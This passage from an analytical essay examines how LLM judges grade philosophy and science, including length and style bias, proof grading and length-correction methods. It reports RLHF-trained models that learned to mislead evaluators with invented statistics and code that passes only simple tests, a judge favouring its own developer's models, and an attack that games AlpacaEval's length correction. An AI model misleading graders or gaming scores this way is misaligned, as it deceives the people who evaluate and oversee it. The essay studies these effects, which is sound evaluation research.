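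Researchers could show how much length matters by reporting the ranking error of a program that only counts words. If the program did nearly as well as a language model, high scores on LMCA would be weak evidence of philosophical judgement. Researchers could also train the judge as before and then test it only on pairs where the weaker critique is longer.

Style could also bias the experts' ratings. Cooper and colleagues hid the authors' identities, except for some early ratings, but they acknowledge that raters could often tell when a language model had written a critique. A rater who expects such critiques to be poor may read them less charitably, which would make an unbiased LLM judge seem too generous. The raters may also have recognised critiques by themselves or their colleagues. These effects could explain some of the smaller disagreements between judges and experts, but they are unlikely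 to explain most of the gap between an expert's rating of 0.1 and Qwen's 0.72.

The LLM judges may have slightly influenced the experts' marks. Cooper looked again at the critiques on which she disagreed most with the strongest judges and revised some of her marks. In a later test, she felt that the judges' opinions had helped her little more than checking her own work did. Any influence would probably have brought her marks closer to the judges', making the judges look slightly more accurate than they were.

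### Harsh marks for debate speeches

LLM judges don't overrate every kind of weak argument. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models mark 631 opening speeches, averaging about 600 words, from debates on public questions such as whether to ban anonymous posts online. For each speech, 15 experienced annotators had already rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech.

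The stronger judges ranked the speeches much as the annotators did, but they gave lower marks, especially to speeches by machines. Qwen-2.5-72B, an older relative of the model in the training study, gave an average of about 1.5 to speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The annotators' average for those speeches was almost two points higher. Qwen and the annotators both gave human debaters about 4.

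The judges were not as harsh on a more recent model. Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches and showed them to five of the best judges. All five rated them above the speeches by expert human debaters. GPT-2's prose is often incoherent, which makes its speeches easy to mark down, while GPT-4.1 writes fluently whether or not its argument is good. The judges may therefore be relying on fluency, or they may be correctly recognising that GPT-4.1's arguments are better.

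The format of the speeches makes it hard to choose between these explanations. GPT-4.1's speeches were divided into paragraphs, with an introduction, three arguments and a summary. The human debaters spoke theirs aloud, and the judges read transcripts. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that the judges' known sensitivity to style may have contributed to GPT-4.1's lead, but they had no human ratings of its speeches for comparison. Researchers could test this by editing the debaters' transcripts into equally tidy prose and having both people and LLM judges rate them alongside GPT-4.1's speeches.

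## Why can style distort philosophy scores more than science scores?

A grader who spots a wrong number in a physics answer will mark it down however well it reads. Philosophical essays seldom contain anything so decisive, so a small preference for length or polish can change more of a grader's verdicts. The main cause is the difficulty of checking the answer rather than the subject itself. People and LLM judges also overrate flawed programs and proofs when they have no good way to find the flaws.

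Most of the evidence comes from physics, mathematics and programming. The evidence closest to philosophy comes from a collection of short essays on the history and philosophy of physics.

### The same judges on physics questions and essays

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark physics work. The work consisted of 771 answers to university exam questions, 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions, and essays of about 300 words. The essay topics included interpretations of quantum mechanics, the history of electricity, and the debate between Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn. Popper thought that science progresses by refuting theories, while Kuhn thought that scientists mostly work within a shared framework until a crisis overturns it.

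The main comparison is of rank-order agreement, which is how closely two graders agree on the order of the same work from best to worst, whatever marks they give. Yeadon and colleagues measured it with Spearman's correlation, ρ, which is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Work | ρ with human marks, no solution or guidance | ρ with human marks, with solution or guidance |
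|---|---|---|
| University exam questions | 0.61 to 0.69 | not tested |
| School and textbook questions | 0.72 to 0.85 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Scientific plots (three judges) | 0.84 to 0.91 | not tested |
| Essays | −0.01 to 0.15 | −0.10 to 0.05 |

The plots, which came at the end of coding exercises, had no answer key, but the judges and the human markers used the same scale from 0 to 5, which mentioned visible features such as axes, units and labels. Apparently a judge can rank work well without a key if it is told what to look for and can see it.

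On the essays, none of the judges' correlations was clearly different from zero. The human markers also barely agreed with each other. The average correlation between two markers was 0.054, among five who had experience of the course and didn't know who had written the essays.

Such weak agreement limits how well any judge could have done. Yeadon and colleagues compared the judges with the average of the five human marks. If the markers' errors were independent, the reliability of that average is roughly

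(5 × 0.054) / (1 + 4 × 0.054) ≈ 0.22.

A judge that perfectly detected whatever quality the markers had in common would correlate with their average mark at about √0.22 ≈ 0.47. When Yeadon and colleagues averaged the marks of all five LLM judges, the correlation was 0.09, well below this ceiling. But the ceiling is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the agreement between human markers runs from −0.21 to 0.31. The essay results are therefore poor evidence that LLM judges can't mark essays, and Yeadon and colleagues warn against reading them that way.

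The essays may also have differed little in quality. The human markers gave essays near the bottom of the range an average of 12.2 out of 20, and those near the top 14.2. The physics answers, by contrast, ranged from completely wrong to completely right, and it is easier to rank a right answer above a wrong one than to rank two decent essays on Popper.

A further test suggests that the judges' essay marks were not just random. Yeadon and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark the essays six times without guidance. Its rankings correlated with one another at 0.82 but with the human ranking at only 0.15, so it was responding consistently to something in the essays that the human markers' average did not reflect. That could have been length or polish, but it could also have been accuracy about physics. Yeadon and colleagues did not test for a bias towards wordiness, so their study shows only that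 style could have had a large effect on the essay marks.

### Why the essay marks were low

The LLM judges with no guidance gave the essays an average of 52.4 out of 100, while the human markers gave 66.3. So the lack of an answer key doesn't always inflate marks. Part of the gap may come from the prompt for marking essays, which included the instruction to "be strict about what earns credit". The prompt for marking exam questions without a solution had no such instruction.

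If a judge were equally harsh on every essay, the essays would stay in the same order, but the judge's average essay mark couldn't be compared with its average on physics questions, where it may be less harsh. The judges also differed greatly in how closely they matched human markers. On a typical essay, Grok 4.1's mark was 9.6 away from the human average, and Gemini 3 Pro's was 25.1 away.

Showing the judges five sets of essays with their human marks taught them roughly what marks people give, but not which essays people thought were better. The judges' average rose to 64.0, and the typical error of their combined mark fell from 13.4 to 3.2, less than the 6.8 by which two human markers typically differed. The rank-order agreement, however, remained close to zero (0.03).

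Yeadon and colleagues illustrate the problem with five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A judge that gives them 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12 respectively has the right average and spread, but ranks the essays in reverse order. Realistic marks are therefore weak evidence that a philosophy judge can tell good essays from bad ones.

The collection included AI-written essays, so it could be used to test whether the judges favoured them. The human markers gave human-written and AI-written essays almost the same average marks, 66.2 and 66.4. The LLM judges gave lower marks to the AI-written essays in nearly every condition. Without guidance, the judges' combined mark was also 5.4 marks further from the human mark on AI-written essays than on human-written ones.

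This is the opposite of untrained Qwen's pattern with weak philosophical critiques. The essays came from a study published in 2024, so older models wrote the AI essays, and newer judges may have noticed mistakes that the human markers missed. The judges may also have disliked something in the older models' prose, since a style bias can lower marks as well as raise them.

### How much room style has

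A simple model shows how the same style bias can matter a great deal in one comparison and hardly at all in another. Suppose a judge chooses between texts A and B. Let q be A's advantage in argument and s its advantage in style, both in log-odds. The chance that A wins is then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + s)).

Kilov and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model for moral reasoning. Here, the difference between two texts is split into argument and style. If text A's style adds 0.8 to its log-odds of winning and the arguments are equally good, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 69%. If A contains a visible error that subtracts 4, the same style raises its chance only from 1.8% to 3.9%.

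| What A's weaker argument costs it (log-odds) | A wins, equal style | A wins, better style (+0.8) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 69.0% | 19.0 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 45.0% | 18.1 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 23.1% | 11.2 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 2.1 |

The judge is equally biased in every row, and the better style always multiplies A's odds of winning by e^0.8, or about 2.2. But if A had almost no chance of winning, it still has almost none after this increase.

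The answer with the worse argument is likely to win when its advantage in style is larger than its disadvantage in argument. If A's argument is worse by 0.5, A should win 38% of the time, but its better style raises this to 57%. Gaps this small are common in the most comparable real data. In Kilov and colleagues' experiments, the models and the human respondents differed by at most 0.35 in identifying the relevant features of a moral problem.

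The 0.8 is invented, but an effect of that size is plausible for some judges. When Lee and colleagues added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers, its log-odds of beating GPT-3.5 fell by about 1.6, though the judge was an older model and the answers weren't philosophy.

An error lowers a text's score only if the judge notices it. Suppose a judge notices a serious error half the time and otherwise considers the two texts equally good. The flawed text wins 26% of comparisons when the styles are equal and 36% when it has the better style. Style therefore changes the win rate by about 10 percentage points, five times as much as when the judge always notices the error. This means style can affect the judgment of a long proof with a mistake as much as it affects the judgment of two essays of similar quality.

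The model also assumes that style and argument affect scores separately. But fluent prose might make an error harder to notice, in which case style would distort scores more than the table shows.

Style can't affect a score that a program computes from an answer key, which makes it harder to compare progress in philosophy with progress in science.

### How a lag of 18 points can look like 10

Suppose a developer has an older and a newer model. The older one scores 50 in both science and philosophy. The newer one scores 70 in science, where a program checks the answers against a key. The true quality of its philosophy has risen only from 50 to 52, but its essays are longer, more polished and more assertive than the older model's. An LLM judge adds 4 points for length, 3 for polish and 1 for tone, so the philosophy score is

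52 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 60.

Philosophy really lags science by 18 points, but the scores show a lag of only 10. The developer would also think the model's philosophy had improved by 10 points when it had improved by only 2.

These numbers are invented, and they assume that a point of philosophy is worth the same as a point of science, which would be very hard to establish for real tests. But they illustrate that only the change in style between the models distorts the comparison, because the older model's score of 50 already includes whatever credit the judge gave for its style. If both models wrote equally long essays, even a judge with a strong length bias would add the same amount to both scores.

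The recent tests of length bias found that not every judge favours longer answers. The result changes if the judge ignores or penalises the extra length but still rewards polish and tone.

| Effect of the extra length on the mark | Philosophy score | Apparent lag behind science |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 60 | 10 |
| 0 | 56 | 14 |
| −4 | 52 | 18 |
| −8 | 48 | 22 |

A judge that deducts 4 points for length gives the right score, but only because this unfair penalty cancels its unfair reward for polish and tone. If the developer's next model makes the same arguments at the older model's length, its score will rise to 56 although its philosophy is no better. A judge that deducts 8 points makes philosophy seem to have got worse when it has slightly improved.

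An evaluator who sees only the final scores can't tell how much style affected them. A score of 60 could be a true 60 from a judge with no style bias, or a true 52 plus 8 points for style.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Scores for science and other factual tasks can have similar errors when people have to judge the answers themselves. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. Both kinds of task had correct answers, but the people judging didn't see them.

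For the reading questions, a model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own tests. All the evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

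Wen and colleagues compared each model before and after RLHF, which trains models on people's preferences. The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes more convincing. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading questions and from 29.6% to 47.9% on the programming problems.

On the programming problems, the evaluators spent slightly longer on each program after the training and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not simply making less effort.

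The reading model had become better at arguing for wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. In one case, it made up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. An invented neuroscience experiment in an essay on free will could mislead a philosopher in the same way.

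The programs misled people in a different way. They had become harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests instead of following the code. Wen and colleagues had trained the model by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, and it had apparently learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

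The training changed the content of the answers as well as their style, so style alone doesn't explain these results. The models were also small, and the evaluators had little time. But the results show that persuasive errors can mislead graders even when a task has a definite right answer, if the graders don't have that answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead, the models' answers misled people far less often.

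### When the judge has to follow a proof

Mathematical proofs are a better comparison with philosophy than numerical answers are, because grading a proof, like grading philosophy, requires following an argument. A proof can also reach a true conclusion through faulty reasoning. But mathematicians usually agree on whether a step is valid, so a weak proof is easier to identify than a weak philosophical argument.

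In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had 11 models attempt the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. Human experts marked the proofs out of a total of 42. The researchers then gave three LLM judges a marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked proof. Two of the judges, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, gave marks that were far too high.

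| Model that wrote the proofs | Human experts | o4-mini as judge | o3-mini as judge | Claude 3.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 23.3 |
| Flash-Thinking | 1.8 | 4.4 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 | 17.1 |

The largest error was o3-mini's mark for its own proofs, which was about 22 times the experts' mark. o3-mini also gave its highest total to QwQ, although the experts thought QwQ's proofs were nearly worthless and DeepSeek-R1's were the best.

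Petrov and colleagues suspect that presentation affected the judges' scores. QwQ often wrote simple solutions, which may have been easy for the judges to follow. Flash-Thinking often gave several solutions at once or organized them poorly. o3-mini gave it much lower marks than QwQ, although the experts rated it slightly higher. o3-mini seems to have rewarded tidiness, but Petrov and colleagues did not test this by tidying the messy proofs.

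The third judge, o4-mini, came closer to the experts' marks but favoured models made by OpenAI, its own developer. After adjusting for differences in the experts' marks, it gave those models' proofs 41% more points. An evaluator comparing models from several companies would need to know about this bias even if the judge's average marks looked accurate.

Later studies have found better judges, though the results depend on how researchers measure success. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on 840 solutions by 14 models. The grader's average marks for each model correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. But each average covered many solutions, so a mistake on one proof could cancel a mistake on another. The paper still recommends that people check individual marks.

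Some LLM judges still mark university mathematics too generously. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 people with doctoral-level training and seven LLM judges marked more than 1,300 AI-written proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Claude Opus 4.5's average marks were up to 0.18 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Gonzalez and colleagues say that judges sometimes reward persuasive language in an unsound proof, and they cite earlier evidence that judges rely on style. Inflated marks alone don't show that style is the cause, since a judge that missed the errors would also mark too high.

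Other judges are too harsh. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a language model agreed with graduate teaching assistants on 67% of marks for the quality of students' solutions, while graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other on 87%. The model often identified real mistakes but penalised them more heavily. It also took marks off for skipping steps that the course allowed students to omit. A judge like this would tend to prefer longer proofs because they were more explicit, rather than because of their length.

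In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 olympiad problems. This produced 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs that kept much of the wording of good ones, which made the errors harder to spot from the prose. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and gives more weight to large disagreements. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. The best LLM judge reached 0.53 with the proof alone, and none reached 0.70 even with a correct solution and a marking scheme.

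With that extra material, Kimi K2.5 scored about 2 marks out of 7 too high on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.6 too low. On a similar set of AI-generated proofs, Qwen3.5-27B, without its built-in reasoning, scored 3.4 points too low when it had no solution and 1.5 too high when it had one. So access to a solution can change the direction of a judge's bias as well as its size.

A judge has more chances to miss a mistake in a long proof. *GTBench* (2026), a test of proofs in graph theory, found only moderate to substantial agreement between a judge and human experts, and suggests that the judge had trouble with subtle errors about definitions. Philosophers make similar errors, such as using "free" to mean "uncaused" in one premise and "uncoerced" in the next.

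### The subject or the check?

Whether judges can check an answer seems to matter more than its subject. The clearest evidence comes from Yeadon and colleagues, who had judges mark the same physics answers with and without the correct solutions. Without the solutions, all five judges gave full marks to 13 answers that human markers had given zero. One answer calculated the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool as 4,198,320 newtons, with plausible working and the right units. It had left out atmospheric pressure, and the correct force was about seven times as large. When the judges had the solutions and could check the numbers, there were only two such cases.

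Having an answer to check against can also make a weak judge more accurate. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that cheap judges were as accurate as the leading models when given a reference solution, whereas similar research found them about 10% less accurate than those models.

But a solution helps only if it is correct and the judge uses it well. When Yeadon and colleagues supplied false solutions, five answers that human markers had given full marks received zero from all five judges. Correct solutions also increased the number of right answers that every judge rejected, from 9 to 12, because the judges could mistake an unfamiliar wording or a rounded number for an error. This mistake would be especially likely in philosophy, where a judge with a model essay on free will might mark down a good argument because the model essay doesn't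 contain it.

A judge can also know the right conclusion and still miss faulty reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found that giving LLM judges the correct answers to hard physics questions helped them catch solutions with wrong answers, but not solutions that reached the right answer through a faulty step. So even if we had a reliable answer key for the major questions of philosophy, it would be of limited help in grading the arguments.

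Some philosophical errors are easy to check once a grader looks for them, like the one about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs in the bad critique. Experts grading philosophy can also agree much more than the physics markers did about their essays. A perfect judge could score at most about 0.85 on Cooper and colleagues' critiques and about 0.47 on the physics essays. The detailed rubric, the stated positions and the wide range of quality probably made the critiques easier to grade.

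The subject still matters indirectly because it affects how often graders can check an answer. Many physics questions have a numerical answer, and a formal proof checker can verify some mathematics, but no program can determine whether philosophical zombies are possible. Grading most philosophical essays therefore depends more on judgement, and more of these essays end up in close comparisons, where style has the largest effect.

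A developer could make the comparison fairer by having the same LLM judge mark scientific explanations without a key. In the example of the two model generations, a judge that added 8 points for style in both subjects would give scores of 78 for science and 60 for philosophy, which preserves the true gap of 18 points. In practice, style would probably add less to the science score, because the judge would catch some scientific errors even without a key. If style added only 3 points in science, the scores would be 73 and 60, and the gap would still be 5 points too small.

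## Can the effect of length be removed without punishing thorough arguments?

The effect of length can be only partly removed without punishing thorough arguments. An evaluator can estimate how much extra words raise a score and subtract that amount, compare only texts of similar length, or divide each score by length. But these methods adjust for length whether the extra words are padding or a reply to the strongest objection, so they can all take away credit that a thorough argument has earned. For philosophical essays, the safest control is usually a word limit that every writer knows in advance.

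Researchers developed most of these methods for chatbots' answers to everyday requests. The exception is a benchmark of moral reasoning, which has the harshest correction for length.

### Estimating what length adds

AlpacaEval is an automated test in which a chatbot answers 805 everyday instructions and an LLM judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The chatbot's score is its win rate. In 2024, a version of GPT-4 served as both baseline and judge. When researchers told the baseline model to give as much detail as possible, it beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time, and when they told it to be concise, it beat them 22.9% of the time.

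Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with separate terms for the model, the difference in length and the question:

P(m beats b) = σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / SD(d)) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x],

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The first term is the general advantage of model m over the baseline b. In the second term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, SD(d) is its standard deviation, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge's choice. The tanh function levels off, so increasing an already large difference has little further effect. In the third term, γ_x is the difficulty of question x for the baseline, and the ψs allow difficulty to affect the two models differently.

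After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability of winning for each question, and average the results. The corrected win rate is a prediction, since they don't shorten any answers or ask the judge to compare them again.

Suppose the quality of one system's essays adds 0.2 to their log-odds of winning, and their length adds 0.6. Their win rate is then σ(0.8), or 69%. Setting the length term to zero lowers it to σ(0.2), or 55%, which removes most of the system's apparent lead.

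The correction made it much harder for a model to raise its AlpacaEval score by being wordy. Before the correction, the baseline model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. After the correction, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. Across several models, the relative variation between concise, ordinary and verbose answers fell from 25% to 10%.

The corrected ranking was also closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the comparison covered only 38 models and the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Even a close match with Chatbot Arena can't show that the length bias has gone, because its voters also tend to choose longer answers.

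### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, measured that tendency in *Does style matter?* (2024). It already ranked models with a Bradley–Terry regression, to which it added terms for length and for the number of markdown headers, lists and bold passages. The regression uses relative differences, (A − B) / (A + B), so a gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) counts for much more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 520 and 500 (0.02).

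The coefficient for length was 0.249, while the coefficients for formatting ranged from 0.019 to 0.031. If LMSYS scaled the features by their standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of the votes. Controlling for style lowered GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

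The coefficients also show how a regression can attribute one feature's effect to another. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when LMSYS controlled only for formatting, but fell to 0.031 when it also controlled for length, presumably because long answers contain more lists. The regression has no measure of each answer's quality, so if longer answers tend to be better reasoned, the length coefficient will likewise include some of the effect of better reasoning. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer both longer and better.

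The leaderboard, now called Arena, still describes this method on its current site, where *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, lists the same four features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, to the regression. Arena planned to offer this version for every category of question, but cautions that a positive tone may go with better answers. Adding features lets the regression remove more of the effect of style, but none of these features measures whether an essay answers an objection.

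### Correcting a judge that had no bias

A length correction can penalise good arguments even when the judge was fair. Suppose a judge ignores length and gives an essay 2 points for each objection it answers well, and each answer takes about 200 words. Marks then rise by 1 point for every 100 words. One essay answers three objections in 900 words, and another answers one objection in 500 words. The first deserves its lead of 4 points, but a correction based on that rate would deduct exactly 4 points for the extra 400 words and leave the essays tied.

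Something similar would probably happen with Cooper and colleagues' critiques, since the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong.

Usually some of the effect of length is bias and some is merit. In the earlier example, length gave one system an advantage of 0.6. If 0.4 of this came from good replies to objections and 0.2 from the judges' preference for long essays, the fair win rate is σ(0.2 + 0.4), or 65%. The uncorrected figure of 69% is 4 points too high, but the corrected figure of 55% is 10 points too low.

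Even the estimate of 0.6 may be unreliable. If one system always writes 1,000 words and the other always writes 500, a 69% win rate is consistent with an advantage of 0.2 from quality and 0.6 from length, or with 0.6 from quality and 0.2 from length. More essays with the same length gap wouldn't show which is right. The evaluator needs the gap to vary from question to question, and enough questions to see how the judge's choices vary with it. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, far more than most evaluators could set as philosophy essays.

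A developer could also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues describe an attack that cuts a model's answers to a few characters, except for those that are about as long as the baseline's and much better. Because the shortened answers lose and the full-length ones win, the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do well at equal length. Under this attack, GPT-4's win rate was 3.7% before the correction and 25.9% after it. They therefore added a small penalty to the regression for attributing too much to length. This lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

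### Comparing texts of similar length

Matching answers by length avoids the need to predict how they would compare at equal length. Hu and colleagues divide a response's quality into desirability and information mass, and found that information mass grows with the number of words. They therefore had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length bands, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference answer in the same band. This greatly reduces the advantage of writing more, while an answer can still win by using its words better.

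Hu and colleagues compared this method with the regression, using human preferences as a check. They gave GPT-4 three different instructions and measured how often its answers beat reference answers also written by GPT-4.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, ordinary comparison | LLM judge, ordinary comparison | LLM judge, corrected by regression | People, similar lengths | LLM judge, similar lengths |
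|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be relevant, logical and detailed | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

People preferred the relevant, logical and detailed answers 66.7% of the time, but the regression put those answers' win rate at 49.4%. Hu and colleagues take gaps like this as a sign that the regression is unreliable. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because the people may have had a length bias that the regression correctly removed.

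The comparisons at similar lengths are better evidence of over-correction. The regression is supposed to predict the win rate at equal length, and it predicted that these answers would do no better than the reference answers. When the lengths were similar, people preferred these answers 58.9% of the time, so the regression had apparently removed about 9 percentage points that reflected merit rather than length. For the answers that were only detailed, its prediction was within 2 points of the human figure.

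However, the two kinds of comparison used different reference answers. AlpacaEval's averaged 363 words, and GPT-4 may have padded some of the new ones to reach the required length, which would make them easier to beat. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that shortening or expanding an answer to fit a length band can change its quality.

Matching can also show how much of an improvement remains once length is controlled. Hu and colleagues tested TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. The training made the largest model's answers about 45% longer and raised its win rate by 8.3 percentage points in ordinary comparisons. Against reference answers of similar length, the gain was 7.0 points. For the smallest model, the gain fell from 4.7 points to 3.2. Longer answers therefore explained less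 than half of the improvement in both models.

Bands 200 words wide are too loose for short philosophical texts. An objection of 210 words and one of 390 fall into the same band, though only the longer one has room for a reply and a rejoinder. An evaluator could instead require the two lengths to be within 10% of each other. But if the essays already exist, this may leave few pairs. If one system rarely writes fewer than 1,500 words and the other rarely writes more than 1,000, there may be none.

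### Dividing a moral reasoning score by length

*MoReBench* (2025) is a benchmark much closer to philosophy. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with a rubric of at least 20 criteria. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the rubrics, and an LLM judge decides whether a text meets each criterion.

In one dilemma, a climber on a Himalayan research expedition shows early signs of altitude sickness, and the leader must decide whether to turn back and lose data that might help patients. A text earns credit for considering that others may be in danger too if the strongest climber is ill, and loses credit for recommending that the team leave him behind. The experts weighted each criterion from −3 to +3, with negative weights for faults.

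The Regular score is the total weight of the criteria that a text satisfies, divided by the total weight of all the criteria, with minus signs ignored in both totals. A negative criterion describes a fault, and a text satisfies it by avoiding that fault. The printed formula codes each criterion as −1 or 1, which would produce scores from −100 to 100. But the benchmark's stated range is 0 to 100, and the published results fit a coding of 0 or 1.

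With this coding, no score can be negative. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with similar rubrics, subtracts points for faults and then raises any negative result to zero, so an answer with no merits and several faults gets the same score as one with no merits and no faults. Negative scores would also distort a length correction. Dividing −0.2 by 2 gives −0.1, so making a bad answer longer would raise its score.

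The Hard score corrects the Regular score for length:

Hard score = Regular score × 1,000 / length in characters.

According to Scale Labs, the length used is each model's average over all its responses. The benchmark corrects for length because a longer text has more chances to meet criteria, and to reward efficient reasoning.

The penalty is severe enough that a model scoring 0.8 with an average of 2,000 characters drops to 0.4, below a model that scores 0.6 with 1,000 characters. A model with a score above 0.5 can never make up for doubling its length, because it would need a score above 1. This is true even if the added text contains the only serious reply to the main objection.

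The published scores for final answers show what this does to a ranking of 14 models. The table gives six of them.

| Model | Regular score (rank) | Average length in characters | Hard score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.6 (1st) | 5,995 | 12.9 (9th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0 (4th) | 6,398 | 11.7 (13th) |
| GPT-5 | 73.2 (7th) | 4,019 | 18.2 (3rd) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 69.9 (12th) | 6,213 | 11.3 (14th) |
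| Claude Opus 4.1 | 65.5 (13th) | 2,274 | 28.8 (2nd) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 (14th) | 2,069 | 30.6 (1st) |

The two models with the lowest Regular scores have the highest Hard scores. Across all 14 models, ranking by Hard score gives almost the same order as ranking from the shortest average answer to the longest (ρ = 0.99). The longest average answer is about three times the length of the shortest, while the highest Regular score is only 1.2 times the lowest, so length largely determines the result of the division.

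A model could also do well on the Hard score by saying almost nothing. Negative criteria carry about 10% of the total weight, and a text gets that credit just by avoiding the faults. Suppose a model answered every dilemma with this 98-character sentence: "This is a hard choice, and you should think carefully about everyone it affects before you decide." Even if it met none of the positive criteria, its Regular score would be about 10 and its Hard score about 100, more than three times Claude Sonnet 4's Hard score.

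The benchmark's main results come from reasoning traces, the text that a model generates before its final answer. For closed models such as GPT-5, the benchmark usually uses summaries of the traces, so the correction depends partly on how short the summaries are. GPT-oss-120b, which has short traces and long final answers, ranks second of the 14 models on the Hard score for traces but last on the Hard score for final answers. Anyone using the benchmark as evidence about philosophical writing should use the results for final answers.

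Dividing a score by the text's length is reasonable if the evaluator wants to know how much relevant moral reasoning a model offers per character. It is a poor way to remove length bias, because it deducts the same proportion for a given length whatever the judge's bias is. It penalises longer texts even if the judge has no length bias or prefers short texts.

Dubois and colleagues also tried dividing AlpacaEval win rates more gently, by a function of the difference in length that levels off when the difference is large. This reduced the variation between concise, ordinary and verbose answers to 15%, compared with 10% for the regression, and the adjusted win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with Chatbot Arena. But this method can't distinguish padding from argument either.

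### Why word limits suit essays

When evaluators can commission new essays, they can give all the writers the same word limit. The judge then compares real essays of similar length, and each writer decides which arguments to include. A system that uses 100 words to say that the free will debate is complex has 100 fewer for its argument.

*MoReBench* used this approach to test its rubrics. Six experts wrote a weak, a middling and a strong piece of moral reasoning about each of 30 dilemmas, all with a target length of around 500 words. The rubric scores differed significantly between the three levels of quality, and length is unlikely to explain why, since the target was the same. Other experts wrote strong arguments for the opposite conclusions, and these scored about the same as the first set of strong arguments (0.55 and 0.53). This shows that evaluators can hold length roughly constant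 in moral philosophy and still find differences in quality, although it was a test of the rubrics rather than of word limits.

Writers need to know the length limit before they start. If an evaluator cuts a 1,500-word essay to 1,000 words, it may lose its replies to objections and its conclusion, which tend to come last, and it would then look one-sided. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cut their model's imitations of Dennett at the end of a sentence. This does less damage to an answer of a few sentences than to an essay that builds towards a conclusion. If a system exceeds the limit, the evaluator should ask for a new version.

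Models may also treat a length limit differently than people do. In Aharoni and colleagues' study, GPT-4's moral explanations were 25% longer than the students', although the researchers had set a maximum. A target range, such as 900 to 1,100 words, keeps essays closer in length than a maximum does. But it can force a writer with a short, decisive argument to pad it, so a maximum is better for a task such as giving a single counterexample.

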